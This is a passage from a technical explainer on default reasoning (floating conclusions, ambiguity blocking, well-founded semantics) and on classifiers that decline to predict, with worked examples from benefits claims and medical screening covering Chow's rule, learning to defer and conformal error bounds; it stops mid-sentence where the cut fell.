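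| Grounded extension | Not accepted | Not accepted | Not accepted |

The right answer about r depends on what the letters stand for. Brass gives a rule for games in which a player who cannot move loses: a position is winning if some move from it leads to a position that is not winning. Suppose the only moves are from position A to position B and from B to A. If p means that A is winning and q means that B is winning, this rule produces the first two lines of the program. Let r mean that at least one of the positions is winning. Skeptical reasoning accepts r, but r is false because the game goes on forever and neither player can force a win. If p instead meant that a switch is on and q that it is off, one of them would have to be true, and withholding r would be needlessly cautious.

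The well-founded semantics also limits the effect of a faulty rule. If someone adds s ← not s to the program, it no longer has any answer sets, and skeptical reasoning yields nothing usable about p, q or r. The well-founded semantics marks s as undefined and gives p, q and r the same values as before. Brass suggests regarding "undefined" here as a kind of error value. A designer who shows users the word "undefined" should therefore find out whether it comes from balanced evidence or from a self-contradictory rule.

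### The dispute over floating conclusions

Specialists call r a floating conclusion because every extension supports it, but each by a different argument. In Ginsberg's version of the Nixon case, Quakers tend to be doves, Republicans tend to be hawks, and both doves and hawks are politically extreme, so Nixon seems to be extreme either way. In 1991 Makinson and Schlechta argued that a system should accept such conclusions by looking for statements that all the extensions support, rather than arguments that they all share. Any method that builds a single set of accepted arguments, such as the grounded extension, will miss conclusions that hold however the conflict is resolved. In a persuasive example from Prakken, Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland, which suggests that he is Dutch, but has a Norwegian name, which suggests that he is Norwegian. Both nations like ice skating, so he probably does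 too.

Horty's main counterexample concerns a man whose parents are dying, each with half a million dollars to leave. He wants to put a large deposit on a yacht, which he will lose unless he inherits at least half a million. His brother writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the man. His sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the man. Both siblings have always been reliable, and he can pay for the yacht if either is right. But the letters contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, and both might be. If the father's money goes to the brother and the mother's goes to the sister, the man inherits nothing.

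Most of the people Horty informally asked distrusted the conclusion that the man would inherit. For anyone still unconvinced, Horty suggests imagining that the brother's letter arrives first, when it would be reasonable to rely on it. If the sister's letter should then make the man less confident of inheriting, a floating conclusion is weaker than one supported by a single unopposed argument. Horty traces the mistake of accepting floating conclusions to their resemblance to a valid inference: B or C is true, each implies A, so A is true. That inference needs "B or C" as a premise, but when defaults conflict, nobody has established that one of the extensions is correct.

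Horty considers two objections. The first is that each letter contains two separate claims. If the programmer enters them separately, there are four extensions, including one in which the man inherits nothing, so the unwanted conclusion no longer follows. Horty calls this "wishful formalization" because it adjusts the input until the desired output appears. The second objection is that many people would think the risk justified if the deposit were one dollar, so what counts as a conclusion depends on the stakes. Horty finds this intriguing but notes that such a logic would then have to grade conclusions by how well the premises support them, instead of sorting them into those that follow and those that don't.

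Prakken replies that the counterexamples rely on unstated rules. When one witness says that the suspect stabbed the victim and another says that the suspect shot the victim, we hesitate to conclude that the suspect killed the victim because we assume that contradictory witnesses discredit each other. If a programmer writes that assumption as a rule, the rule disables both testimonies and no floating conclusion arises. The conclusion in the skating example still follows, because a birthplace and a name do not discredit each other. Prakken would therefore keep the principle and add rules for cases where it leads to the wrong conclusion.

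In *On Floating Conclusions*, Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023) later objected that this doesn't explain why some examples seem to have a hidden rule and others don't. They compared four examples in which the floating conclusion seems acceptable with six in which it doesn't. They propose accepting floating conclusions by default, with at least two grounds for rejecting them. One is a conflict that discredits the sources, as with the witnesses. The other is a plausible compromise from which the conclusion does not follow. For example, two default rules might be that people live where they work and that people live where their spouse lives. Mary works in Vancouver and her spouse lives in Toronto, so she probably lives in one of the two. Carol works near Washington and her spouse lives on the other side of the city, so they may well live together in the middle.

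The researchers sorted the ten examples by the opinions of people they asked, mostly academics, and report that opinions on Nixon sometimes changed after an explanation. Still, the comparison of Mary and Carol is strong evidence that the form of the rules cannot settle what to conclude. The two examples have identical rules but differ in whether both alternatives could be false, which depends on geography.

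A floating conclusion could count against the dismissed worker. Suppose one supervisor reports that the worker stole from the till on Monday, and another reports that the worker was absent without leave all that day. The reports are incompatible, but each describes misconduct. A system that accepts floating conclusions would find misconduct and refuse the benefit, although the contradiction is a reason to doubt both supervisors.

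### How far a doubt spreads

Systems that agree on which questions are open can still disagree about what else those questions affect. Defeasible logics, which weigh rules for a conclusion against rules for its opposite, come in two versions. Prakken's example of a man called Dixon shows the difference:

```
Quaker            →  pacifist
Republican        →  not pacifist
pacifist          →  no gun
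lives in Chicago  →  has a gun
```

Dixon is a Quaker, a Republican and a resident of Chicago. The first two rules are equally strong, and the third is stronger than the fourth. Both versions withhold judgment on whether Dixon is a pacifist.

Under ambiguity blocking, the third rule does not apply because the system has not established that Dixon is a pacifist. Nothing then opposes the fourth rule, so the system concludes that Dixon has a gun. Under ambiguity propagation, the system withholds judgment on the gun as well, because the chain from Quaker through pacifist to "no gun" is too weak to establish its conclusion but strong enough to contest the opposite one. Makinson and Schlechta called such chains zombies because they are neither alive nor quite dead. Skeptical reasoning over extensions and the grounded extension also leave the question of the gun open in this example.

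Cutting off doubtful arguments early produces the bolder conclusion about the gun, even though it seems the more cautious method. Prakken therefore considers Horty's ambiguity-blocking skepticism self-defeating in such cases. But Prakken's own remedy for unreliable witnesses can have the same effect. Suppose one spy reports that the enemy has retreated to the mountains, another reports a retreat to the forest, and the system assumes by default that the mountains are safe. The contradiction disables both reports, so the system concludes that the mountains are safe. A commander would do better to send another spy, though Prakken finds the conclusion reasonable.

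Ambiguity blocking makes most sense when one side bears the burden of proof. Suppose dismissed workers are eligible for a benefit by default, misconduct overrides this, and two equally credible witnesses disagree about whether misconduct occurred. An ambiguity-blocking system awards the benefit, which is the right result if the employer has to prove misconduct. An ambiguity-propagating system returns "undecided".

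### The cost of an answer

Comparing all the extensions can take a very long time, since 20 defaults can produce as many as 1,048,576 of them. Thomas and Vollmer report that Gottlob and Stillman independently showed in 1992 that, for propositional default logic (the version without variables), credulous reasoning is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and skeptical reasoning is Π₂ᵖ-complete. This means that each is among the hardest problems in its class. The two classes are counterparts on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by difficulty.

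The first level of the hierarchy includes NP, the problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. On the second level, checking a proposed solution can itself be hard. To show that some extension contains a statement, a solver can guess which defaults apply, but it must then verify that each justification is consistent with the resulting beliefs, which is an NP problem. A solver can refute a skeptical conclusion in the same way, by finding a single extension that lacks the statement.

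Simpler rules take less computation but can express less. Thomas and Vollmer report that theories without negation have at most one extension. If their formulas use only "and", or only "or", a computer can check in polynomial time whether an extension exists. But without negation nobody can write the rule that Republicans are normally not pacifists, so these theories are easier to process partly because they can't express the conflict. The well-founded semantics offers a better trade-off. For a program without variables, every round except the last settles at least one more statement, so there is at most one more round than there are statements.

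Marek and colleagues recall that researchers at first took the complexity results as bad news. But the results describe only the worst case, and answer-set solvers later became fast enough for practical use, including in a decision-support system for space shuttle controllers. Still, whatever the time limit, some inputs will take longer to solve, and the solver then stops without an answer.

A time-out provides less information than an "unknown" that the rules justify. The evidence for the justified "unknown" about Nixon is one extension that lacks "pacifist" and another that lacks "not pacifist". A system can store both, and a reviewer can check them without repeating the search. More computing time will not change the answer, although a new fact or rule might. A solver that ran out of time has not found both extensions. If it found only the extension in which Nixon is a pacifist, it has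 ruled out a skeptical "no", but the answer could still be "yes" or "unknown". Running the solver for longer or simplifying the rules is more useful here than asking the claimant for more documents, which may achieve nothing.

If a computation of the well-founded semantics is interrupted, the system can keep the conclusions it has reached and mark only the remaining statements as unfinished, because later rounds never withdraw what earlier ones established.

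### Choosing a semantics

The choice depends mainly on whether the competing accounts could all be false, and on who should bear the consequences of a doubt.

| Situation | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One of the alternatives must be true | Skeptical reasoning over all answer sets or extensions | It may run out of time |
| All the alternatives could be false, or the sources discredit each other | Well-founded semantics or grounded extension | It withholds some conclusions that are true in every case |
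| A person will choose among the options | Credulous reasoning, with the assumptions behind each option | The user may mistake a possibility for a finding |
| One side bears the burden of proof | Ambiguity blocking | One open question can produce a firm answer to another |

If a large rule base contains several of these situations, its designer can use skeptical reasoning for most questions and add explicit rules for witnesses who contradict each other, as Prakken suggests. Before choosing, the designer can run the four-rule program and the Dixon example through the software to see which conclusions it withholds.

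None of these methods can detect an exception that nobody wrote down. Hunter (2018), in *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation*, accepts that defaults will produce some mistakes, because the people who write them may not know all the exceptions. If the rules state that a struck match lights but omit that a wet one doesn't, the theory has a single extension, no argument attacks the conclusion, and every method in the table concludes that a wet match will light when struck. Suppose the benefit rules count three missed shifts without notice as misconduct, and the dismissed worker missed them while unconscious in hospital. Unless someone has written an exception for medical emergencies, the hospital record doesn't conflict with anything, and the worker is ineligible under even the most cautious semantics.

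## Setting the point at which a classifier declines

The designers of a trained classifier can set the confidence score it must reach before it answers, but they cannot write an exception for a worker who was unconscious in hospital, because the classifier has no written rules to amend. With a threshold of 0.80, the dismissed worker's claim, which scored 0.72, gets no prediction. Whether 0.80 is the right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong prediction is compared with no prediction.

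### Chow's rule

Suppose that a correct prediction costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. If the most probable class has probability *p*, predicting it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, while rejecting the case costs *c* whatever the truth turns out to be. Predicting is therefore at least as cheap as rejecting when

1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c

Under Chow's rule, published in 1970, a classifier declines when the probability of its most likely class is below 1 − *c*, where *c* is how bad declining is relative to a wrong decision. If an agency considers one wrong decision as bad as five referrals to a caseworker, *c* is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.80. If a wrong decision were as bad as 20 referrals, the threshold would be 0.95. With only two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a classifier should never decline if declining is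 more than half as bad as a wrong decision.

The rule assumes that *p* is the true probability. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and a separate threshold for each class can do better. Suppose the benefits classifier is right 75% of the time when it gives "eligible" a score of 0.85, and right 85% of the time when it gives "ineligible" a score of 0.75. A single threshold of 0.80 for both classes accepts the less reliable prediction and rejects the more reliable one. Thresholds of 0.90 for "eligible" and 0.75 for "ineligible" would correct both mistakes.

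### When some errors are worse than others

In medical screening, a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose that a missed disease costs 20, a false alarm costs 1 and a referral to a specialist costs 0.5. If the patient has the disease with probability *q*, the expected costs are:

- 20q for the answer "healthy"
- 1 − q for the answer "diseased"
- 0.5 for a referral

Suppose a missed disease counts as a loss of 20, a false alarm as 1 and a referral as 0.5, and let *q* be the patient's probability of disease. A referral has a lower expected loss than "healthy" when 20*q* > 0.5, which means *q* is above 2.5%. It has a lower expected loss than "diseased" when 1 − *q* > 0.5, which means *q* is below 50%. The system should refer every patient between those two limits.

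| Probability of disease | Cost of "healthy" | Cost of "diseased" | Cost of referral | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Healthy |
| 3% | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 30% | 6.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 60% | 12.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Diseased |

The patient at 3% gets a referral even though the classifier is 97% sure there is no disease, while the patient at 60% gets a diagnosis with much less confidence. A threshold on expected loss can produce both decisions, which no single threshold on the probability of the top class can do. The system calculates the expected loss of each answer and refers the patient if the lower of the two exceeds 0.5.

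Without the option to refer, the system should switch from "healthy" to "diseased" when the probability of disease reaches 1/21, or about 4.8%, where both answers have an expected loss of about 0.95. A referral with a loss above that would never be worth making.

### When nobody can state the cost of a rejection

Many organizations cannot say what a rejection costs, but they know how many cases their staff can review or how many errors they can tolerate. The designer can then set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest selective risk, which is called the bounded-abstention or bounded-coverage model. Alternatively, in the bounded-improvement model, the designer sets a maximum selective risk and looks for the highest coverage.

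Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) that these two models and the cost-based one all lead to the same strategy. For each case, the classifier finds the prediction with the lowest expected loss, and it declines to predict if that loss is above a cut-off. If the loss is exactly at the cut-off, the classifier may need to decide at random whether to predict.

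To see why, return to the 1,000 benefit claims with 100 errors, and suppose that they fall into three groups:

| Number of claims | Chance of error on each | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 10 |
| 300 | 10% | 30 |
| 200 | 30% | 60 |

With a rejection cost of 0.2, the classifier answers the first two groups and declines the third. A coverage target of 80% gives the same result, and so does a maximum selective risk of 5%, because the 800 accepted claims contain 40 errors. A 90% coverage target would require the classifier to answer half of the third group, selected at random because all 200 claims in that group are equally risky.

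An agency that sets a target for coverage or risk therefore implies a rejection cost, whether it means to or not. Any rejection cost between 0.1 and 0.3 would produce the same choice as the 80% target, so the target implies that one error is as bad as about 3 to 10 referrals. Franc and Prusa, in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, derived an explicit relation between the rejection cost and the target risk. An agency can use such a relation to check whether it would accept the rejection cost that its target implies.

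The three formulations stop agreeing when the mix of cases changes. Suppose that 200 of the easiest claims give way to 200 of the hardest, so the groups now contain 300, 300 and 400 claims. If the agency keeps its original setting and adjusts the cut-off to meet it, the results are:

| What the agency fixed | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection cost of 0.2 | Answers 800, 5% wrong | Answers 600, 6% wrong |
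| Coverage of 80% | Answers 800, 5% wrong | Answers 800, 12% wrong |
| Selective risk of 5% | Answers 800, 5% wrong | Answers 480, 5% wrong |

Fixing the coverage protects caseworkers from extra work, but claimants receive more wrong decisions. Fixing the risk prevents that increase in errors but raises the number of referrals from 200 to 520. An agency that picks a target because it cannot put a value on a rejection should at least decide which of these outcomes it would prefer in a month of difficult cases.

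The designer sets the cut-off using held-out cases, which the classifier did not see in training. For 80% coverage, the cut-off is the score that 20% of those cases fall below. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, call this step coverage calibration, although it is unrelated to whether the scores match real frequencies. With 1,000 held-out cases, the coverage on new cases will typically miss the target by about one percentage point, and with 100 cases by about four. A target for the error rate is harder to meet, because a low error rate on the held-out cases may be luck, and ruling that out requires a statistical guarantee.

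### Ambiguity and novelty

Chow's rule works well for ambiguity rejection, because the score falls towards 0.5 where the two classes overlap. The same score can be badly wrong for cases unlike anything in the training data, which are the ones novelty rejection covers.

Suppose that a simple classifier estimates the probability of misconduct from the number of missed shifts, *n*, and that every file in its training data shows between 0 and 10:

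probability of misconduct = 1 / (1 + e^−(n − 5))

At 5 missed shifts the probability of misconduct is 0.5, so the classifier declines. At 8 it is 0.95, and the classifier predicts misconduct. If a clerk types 40 instead of 4, the probability rises from 0.27 to a value so close to 1 that no practical threshold would stop the prediction. The formula measures how far a file is from the boundary between the classes, and a file far outside the training data can be very far from that boundary.

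A novelty rejector that compares new files with the training data would catch the 40. But it would accept a file with 5 missed shifts, because the training data contain many like it, and the classifier would have to guess. A system that receives both kinds of file needs to check for ambiguity as well as novelty.

Gradual change can also make a confidence score unreliable, even when no input looks strange. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* gives the condition under which a stricter threshold cannot lower accuracy on the accepted cases. The classifier must be, on average, no more accurate on the cases in any band of scores than on those above the band. A designer can check this on held-out data before relying on a threshold.

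The condition that accuracy should not fall as the threshold rises nearly held when uncertainty came from sparse data, such as a new user with few ratings. It failed on film ratings split by date, where the confidence score was the number of past observations. Accuracy fell at three points as the threshold rose, as many as with random abstention. A long record of someone's ratings is little help if their taste has changed since. Scores based on recent activity or on disagreement between several models reduced the number of drops to one or two. A held-out set from the same period as the training data would not have revealed the problem, so the check should use the most recent cases available.

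### Where to put the rejector

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish three architectures by how the rejector and the predictor share information.

A separated rejector filters cases before they reach the predictor. At the benefits agency, it could reject a file with 40 missed shifts before the classifier processed it. It works with any predictor, including one already in use, and saves computation when the predictor needs a lot of it. It also makes clear why a case received no prediction. Its weakness is that it uses no information about the predictor's mistakes, so designers typically use it only to reject novel cases.

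A dependent rejector uses the predictor's output, as Chow's rule does. It can therefore detect ambiguity, and it too can extend an existing model. But its decisions are only as reliable as the confidence score it receives. Any dependent rejector that relied only on the formula for missed shifts would make mistakes.

An integrated rejector is part of the predictor, which has "no prediction" as a possible output. Training can optimize prediction and rejection together, which can focus the model on the cases it will answer. However, designing an integrated rejector requires detailed knowledge of the predictor and may require a new training algorithm. The rejector is also harder to explain, because nobody can separate its effect from the predictor's.

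For an agency with a working classifier, the easiest combination to build is a separated novelty filter that runs before the classifier and a dependent threshold applied to its output. A caseworker can then see which of the two rejected a case, and so tell a suspicious entry from a close call. An integrated rejector loses this distinction, so it has to improve accuracy enough to justify the loss, and the evidence that it does is weak.

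### Training a rejector

The simplest dependent rejector, softmax response, requires no training. It uses the highest class probability from an ordinary neural network as the confidence score, and the designer only has to set the cut-off.

Chow's rule assigns a loss of 0 to a correct prediction, 1 to an error and *c* to a rejection. It is hard to train a rejector by minimizing this loss directly, because training proceeds by small adjustments, and most of these change no decisions. The total loss then stays the same, which gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a substitute that changes with small adjustments and still leads to the right decisions.

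Bartlett and Wegkamp analysed such a loss in 2008 for problems with two classes. The model produces a number *z*, where positive means "eligible", negative means "ineligible" and zero means "decline". Let *m* equal *z* if the claimant really is eligible and −*z* if not, so that *m* is positive when the model is on the right side. The loss is:

```
0          if m ≥ 1
1 − m      if 0 ≤ m < 1
1 − a·m    if m < 0,  where a = (1 − c) / c
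```

With *c* = 0.2, *a* equals 4, so the loss rises four times as steeply on the wrong side. If a claimant is eligible with probability *p* and *z* lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss is

p(1 − z) + (1 − p)(1 + 4z) = 1 + (4 − 5p)z

When *p* is above 0.8, the loss falls as *z* grows, so training pushes *z* up to 1. When *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, the best *z* is 0, and below 0.2 it is −1 by symmetry. Minimizing the surrogate therefore reproduces Chow's rule for a rejection cost of 0.2.

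Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) trained a second function, the rejector, alongside the predictor to decide when to decline. This helps most when the predictor is too simple for the problem. For example, a predictor that separates two classes with a straight line when the true boundary is curved can make mistakes far from its line, where its score is high. A threshold on that score would accept those predictions, but the rejector can learn to decline them because it is a separate function of the input.

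In *SelectiveNet* (2019), Geifman and El-Yaniv brought joint training to deep neural networks. Their network has a shared body and three outputs, or heads. One makes the prediction, and a second decides whether to accept it. The third, an auxiliary head used only in training, predicts on every training example so that the body does not learn only from the easy ones. The training loss combines the error on accepted cases, a penalty when coverage falls below a chosen target, and the auxiliary head's error.

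Later comparisons give little reason to choose this design today. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that methods with a special selection head or abstention output did well because they trained better classifiers, not because they selected cases better. Selecting cases by the trained network's ordinary classification scores worked better than using the special head or output. Pugnana and colleagues then compared 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets and found no clear winner. On most measures, the differences were not statistically significant. Softmax response is therefore a sensible starting point, and a more elaborate method should have to outperform it on the agency's own cases.

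### Deferring to a particular expert

Chow's rule charges the same price for every rejection, as if the caseworker who receives the claim were equally reliable on all of them. Learning to defer replaces the fixed price with an estimate of how well a particular expert would do on each case. If an expert's time is free, the system should defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the model:

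| Claim | Model's chance of being right | Caseworker's chance of being right | Better choice | With a fixed threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal work | 70% | 60% | Model answers | Defers |
| Medical absence | 90% | 99% | Caseworker decides | Model answers |

The fixed threshold leads to the worse choice on both claims. The caseworker's advantage on medical absences may come from being able to telephone the hospital for a fact the model does not have, rather than from better judgment.

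*The Confidence Gate Theorem* credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with framing deferral as a way to improve the accuracy and fairness of the human and the model together. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then developed a surrogate loss for a model with an additional "defer" output. On each training example, the loss rewards a high score on the correct class, and also a high score on "defer" if the expert got that example right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing this loss leads to the choices in the table.

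The method requires a record of the caseworker's decisions on cases whose correct outcome is known, and many agencies don't have one. The estimates also apply only to that caseworker, so they become outdated if the caseworker leaves or makes more mistakes as referrals increase, even though the claims and the model haven't changed.

### Why real classifiers fall short of the ideal

At 80% coverage, the benefits classifier still got 5% of the accepted claims wrong. A perfect ranking would have placed all 100 errors at the bottom, so the 800 accepted claims would have contained none. For a classifier with overall accuracy *a*, the best possible accuracy at coverage *k* is:

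```
1        if k ≤ a
a / k    if k > a
```

At 95% coverage, for instance, even a perfect ranking leaves 50 of the 100 errors among the 950 accepted cases, so accuracy is 900/950, or 94.7%.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the difference between this ideal and the real accuracy the selective-classification gap. They trace it to five sources:

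| Source | In the benefits example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Identical files have different outcomes | Cleaner labels, or recording more facts |
| Approximation error | The model is too simple for the pattern | A larger or better pretrained model |
| Ranking error | Some wrong answers score higher than right ones | Combining several models, or training a better score |
| Statistical noise | Too few test claims to set or check the threshold | More held-out claims |
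| Optimization error and shift | Training fell short of the best fit, or the claims have changed | Better training, or adapting the model to new claims |

Rabanser and Papernot describe Bayes noise as irreducible, but this is true only for a fixed set of features. If the outcome depends on whether there was misconduct and the file omits this, no model can remove the resulting noise using the file alone, but a call to the employer can supply the missing information.

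Their theorem states that the gap is at most the sum of these terms. But the formula they print for approximation error does not match their description of it, so the bound can fail. For example, a classifier might always answer "yes" even though the truth is "yes" in only 30% of cases and nothing distinguishes those cases from the rest. At 30% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the real accuracy is 30%, a gap of 70 points. The formula gives 30 points of Bayes noise and zero for every other term except sampling error. Defining approximation error as the shortfall from the best possible rule repairs the bound. But Bayes noise and approximation error then add up to the whole selective risk, so ranking error is not an additional part of it. The terms are therefore more useful as a list of causes to investigate than as amounts that add up to the gap.

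#### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Monotone recalibration cannot repair ranking error, because it replaces each score with a more realistic one but keeps the scores in the same order. Suppose a wrong answer scores 0.90 and a right one 0.85, and recalibration lowers them to 0.75 and 0.70. The wrong answer still ranks higher, so at any given coverage the classifier accepts the same cases as before.

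Recalibration matters when the threshold is based on costs. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the classifier would accept both answers using the original scores but decline both using the recalibrated ones. Recalibration can therefore correct the point at which the classifier starts declining, but it cannot correct the order in which it declines cases.

Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, is a partial exception because it can occasionally change the order of two cases when there are three or more classes. It divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one case scores 0.576 and another 0.512, but dividing the raw outputs by 3 changes those scores to 0.411 and 0.428. They argue that such swaps are rare. Histogram binning, another common method, can make the ranking worse because it gives all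 cases within a range the same score, so the classifier can only choose among them at random.

Rabanser and Papernot tested the argument on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. They compared ordinary softmax scores with three alternatives. One was temperature scaling, and another was an ensemble that averages five separately trained networks. The third was self-adaptive training, which gradually mixes a network's own predictions into its training labels and teaches it to abstain on examples it finds hard. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives these results, in percentage points:

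| Method | Small network: gap | Small network: calibration error | Large network: gap | Large network: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax scores | 8.6 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Self-adaptive training | 8.1 | 11.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Ensemble of five | 6.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The gap here is an average over all levels of coverage. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but barely changed its gap. The ensemble reduced the gap by about a quarter. Self-adaptive training and ensembles also change the predictions, so some of their improvement may not come from better ranking. Switching to the large network reduced the gap more than any change of method did, which fits the finding that selection heads succeeded because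 of better classifiers.

A designer can test for ranking error by training a small second network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If the second network predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with only ten categories, Rabanser and Papernot found that the second network offered almost no improvement. On CIFAR-100, it clearly outperformed softmax scores, with or without temperature scaling, but not the ensemble or self-adaptive training. On photographs of 196 car models, it offered little improvement over the ensemble but more over the other methods.

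#### Harder questions and changed data

The same pattern appeared in a smaller experiment with Gemma 3, Google's family of language models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap was 10.7 points for the version with 4 billion parameters and 8.2 for the one with 12 billion. For the smaller model, the gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 on the noisiest.

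Rabanser and Papernot attribute that contrast to Bayes noise. But they sorted the questions by how much humans and language models agreed on them, and models can disagree with humans either because a question is ambiguous or because it is hard. The contrast therefore cannot show how much of the gap a better model would remove.

The gap also grew as the researchers added stronger blur, noise and other distortions to images, and it was larger when a cancer detector processed tissue slides from a hospital outside its training data. The detector still declined some cases, but its confidence was a less reliable sign of which ones it had wrong. A threshold chosen at one hospital therefore needs checking at another, even if the detector and the disease are the same.

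The gap also weights every error equally, so it needs adjusting before it can rank classifiers for the screening example. Two classifiers with the same accuracy could each accept 800 patients and get 10 of them wrong, and so have identical gaps at that coverage. But if the first raised 10 false alarms and the second missed 10 cases of disease, the errors would total 10 for the first and 200 for the second, with a false alarm weighted 1 and a missed case 20.

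## Bounding the error rate on the cases a classifier accepts

The benefits classifier got 40 of its 800 accepted claims wrong, or 5%. Even if those were held-out claims, the agency can't promise that at most 5% of future answers will be wrong, because the sample may by chance contain unusually few errors. The agency can instead compute an upper confidence bound, which the true error rate is unlikely to exceed.

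### Computing a bound for one threshold

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Hold out labeled cases.
2. Fix a threshold without looking at their outcomes.
3. Count the accepted cases, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*.
4. Find the error rate *b* at which *n* cases would contain *k* errors or fewer only 5% of the time.

In symbols, *b* is the solution of

```
sum over j = 0 … k of  C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j)  =  0.05
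```

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. With 4 errors in 400 accepted cases, the observed error rate is 1% and the bound is about 2.3%. A classifier with a true error rate above 2.3% would produce such a good sample less than 5% of the time. Across many held-out samples, at most one in 20 would give a bound below the true rate.

Even a sample with no errors leaves some doubt, since 0 errors in 400 cases gives a bound of about 0.75%. For the benefits classifier, 40 errors in 800 claims give a bound of about 6.5%. A bound of 5% would require no more than 29 errors in the 800 claims, an observed rate of 3.6%. To reach it, the agency would have to hold out more claims or raise the threshold. But if it raises the threshold after seeing the error count, it is testing a second threshold on the same claims, and the calculation above no longer applies without adjustment.

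### Trying several thresholds

Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If a designer computes bounds for ten thresholds and keeps the most attractive threshold, the chance that its bound is too low could be as high as 50%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% equally among the ten thresholds, so that each bound has at most a 0.5% chance of being too low. The bound for 4 errors in 400 cases then rises from 2.3% to about 3.1%.

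Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, kept this correction small by testing few thresholds. Their procedure sorts the held-out cases by confidence and starts near the middle. If the bound there is below the target, the procedure tries accepting more cases. Otherwise, it tries accepting fewer. Each step halves the remaining range, so 1,000 held-out cases require ten thresholds.

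They tested the procedure on image classifiers, allowing a 0.1% chance that a bound would be too low. ImageNet is a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and under "top five" scoring, an answer counts as right if the true category is among the network's five best guesses.

| Image set | Target error rate | Error rate on new images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
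| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 1.9% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 9.4% | 60% |
| ImageNet, single guess | 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
| ImageNet, top five | 2% | 1.9% | 59% |

No error rate in their tables exceeded its bound. But a weak classifier may have to decline many cases to meet a strict target, as the low coverage on CIFAR-100 shows. The guarantee applies to the bound the procedure reports, which can be well above the target if the confidence scores rank cases badly. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a version in which the search returns only a threshold whose bound meets the target.

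A designer with plenty of labeled cases can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one half of them and computing the bound on the other.

### Abstaining with prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one. To build sets that contain the right label 90% of the time, a designer with 99 held-out claims would proceed as follows:

1. Score each held-out claim as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
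2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. With *n* claims and a permitted failure rate α, its position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new claim, score each possible label in the same way, and include those at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.60, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.40. The dismissed worker's claim, at 0.72 for "eligible" and 0.28 for "ineligible", gets the single label "eligible". A claim at 0.55 and 0.45 gets both labels, so a system that needs one decision should abstain. If the cut-off were 0.20, the worker's claim would get an empty set, because neither label reaches 0.80, and the system should abstain then too.

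The 90% comes from ranking the scores. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, the new claim's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument requires nothing else, so it holds even for a poor classifier, which produces larger sets. For numerical predictions, the set is an interval. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that a guarantee is of limited use if the interval is too wide to inform a decision, and recommends a way to abstain in such cases.

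The 90% guarantee covers all cases taken together, and may not hold for those that get a single answer. If 600 of 1,000 claims get both labels and 400 get one, all 100 permitted errors can fall among the 400, because a set with both labels always contains the correct one. The guarantee would still hold, but 25% of the system's single answers would be wrong.

### Controlling errors directly

Conformal risk control replaces "the set misses the right label" with other measures of loss. For abstention, a designer can count a wrong answer as 1, and a right answer or an abstention as 0. As *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) describes it, the rule amounts to adding one imaginary error to the held-out total. With 999 held-out claims and a limit of 5%, the designer picks the lowest threshold that leaves at most 49 errors, since 49 plus 1 is 5% of 1,000.

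This limits wrong answers to an average of 5% of all incoming claims. If the classifier answers only half of them, up to 10% of its answers could be wrong. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) makes the same distinction and gives a single guarantee covering the error on accepted cases, the acceptance rate and the benefit after the costs of deferral.

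The standard rule depends on the loss never rising as the threshold does. The error rate among accepted cases can rise, as it did with the film ratings split by date. To control that rate, Angelopoulos uses a different loss:

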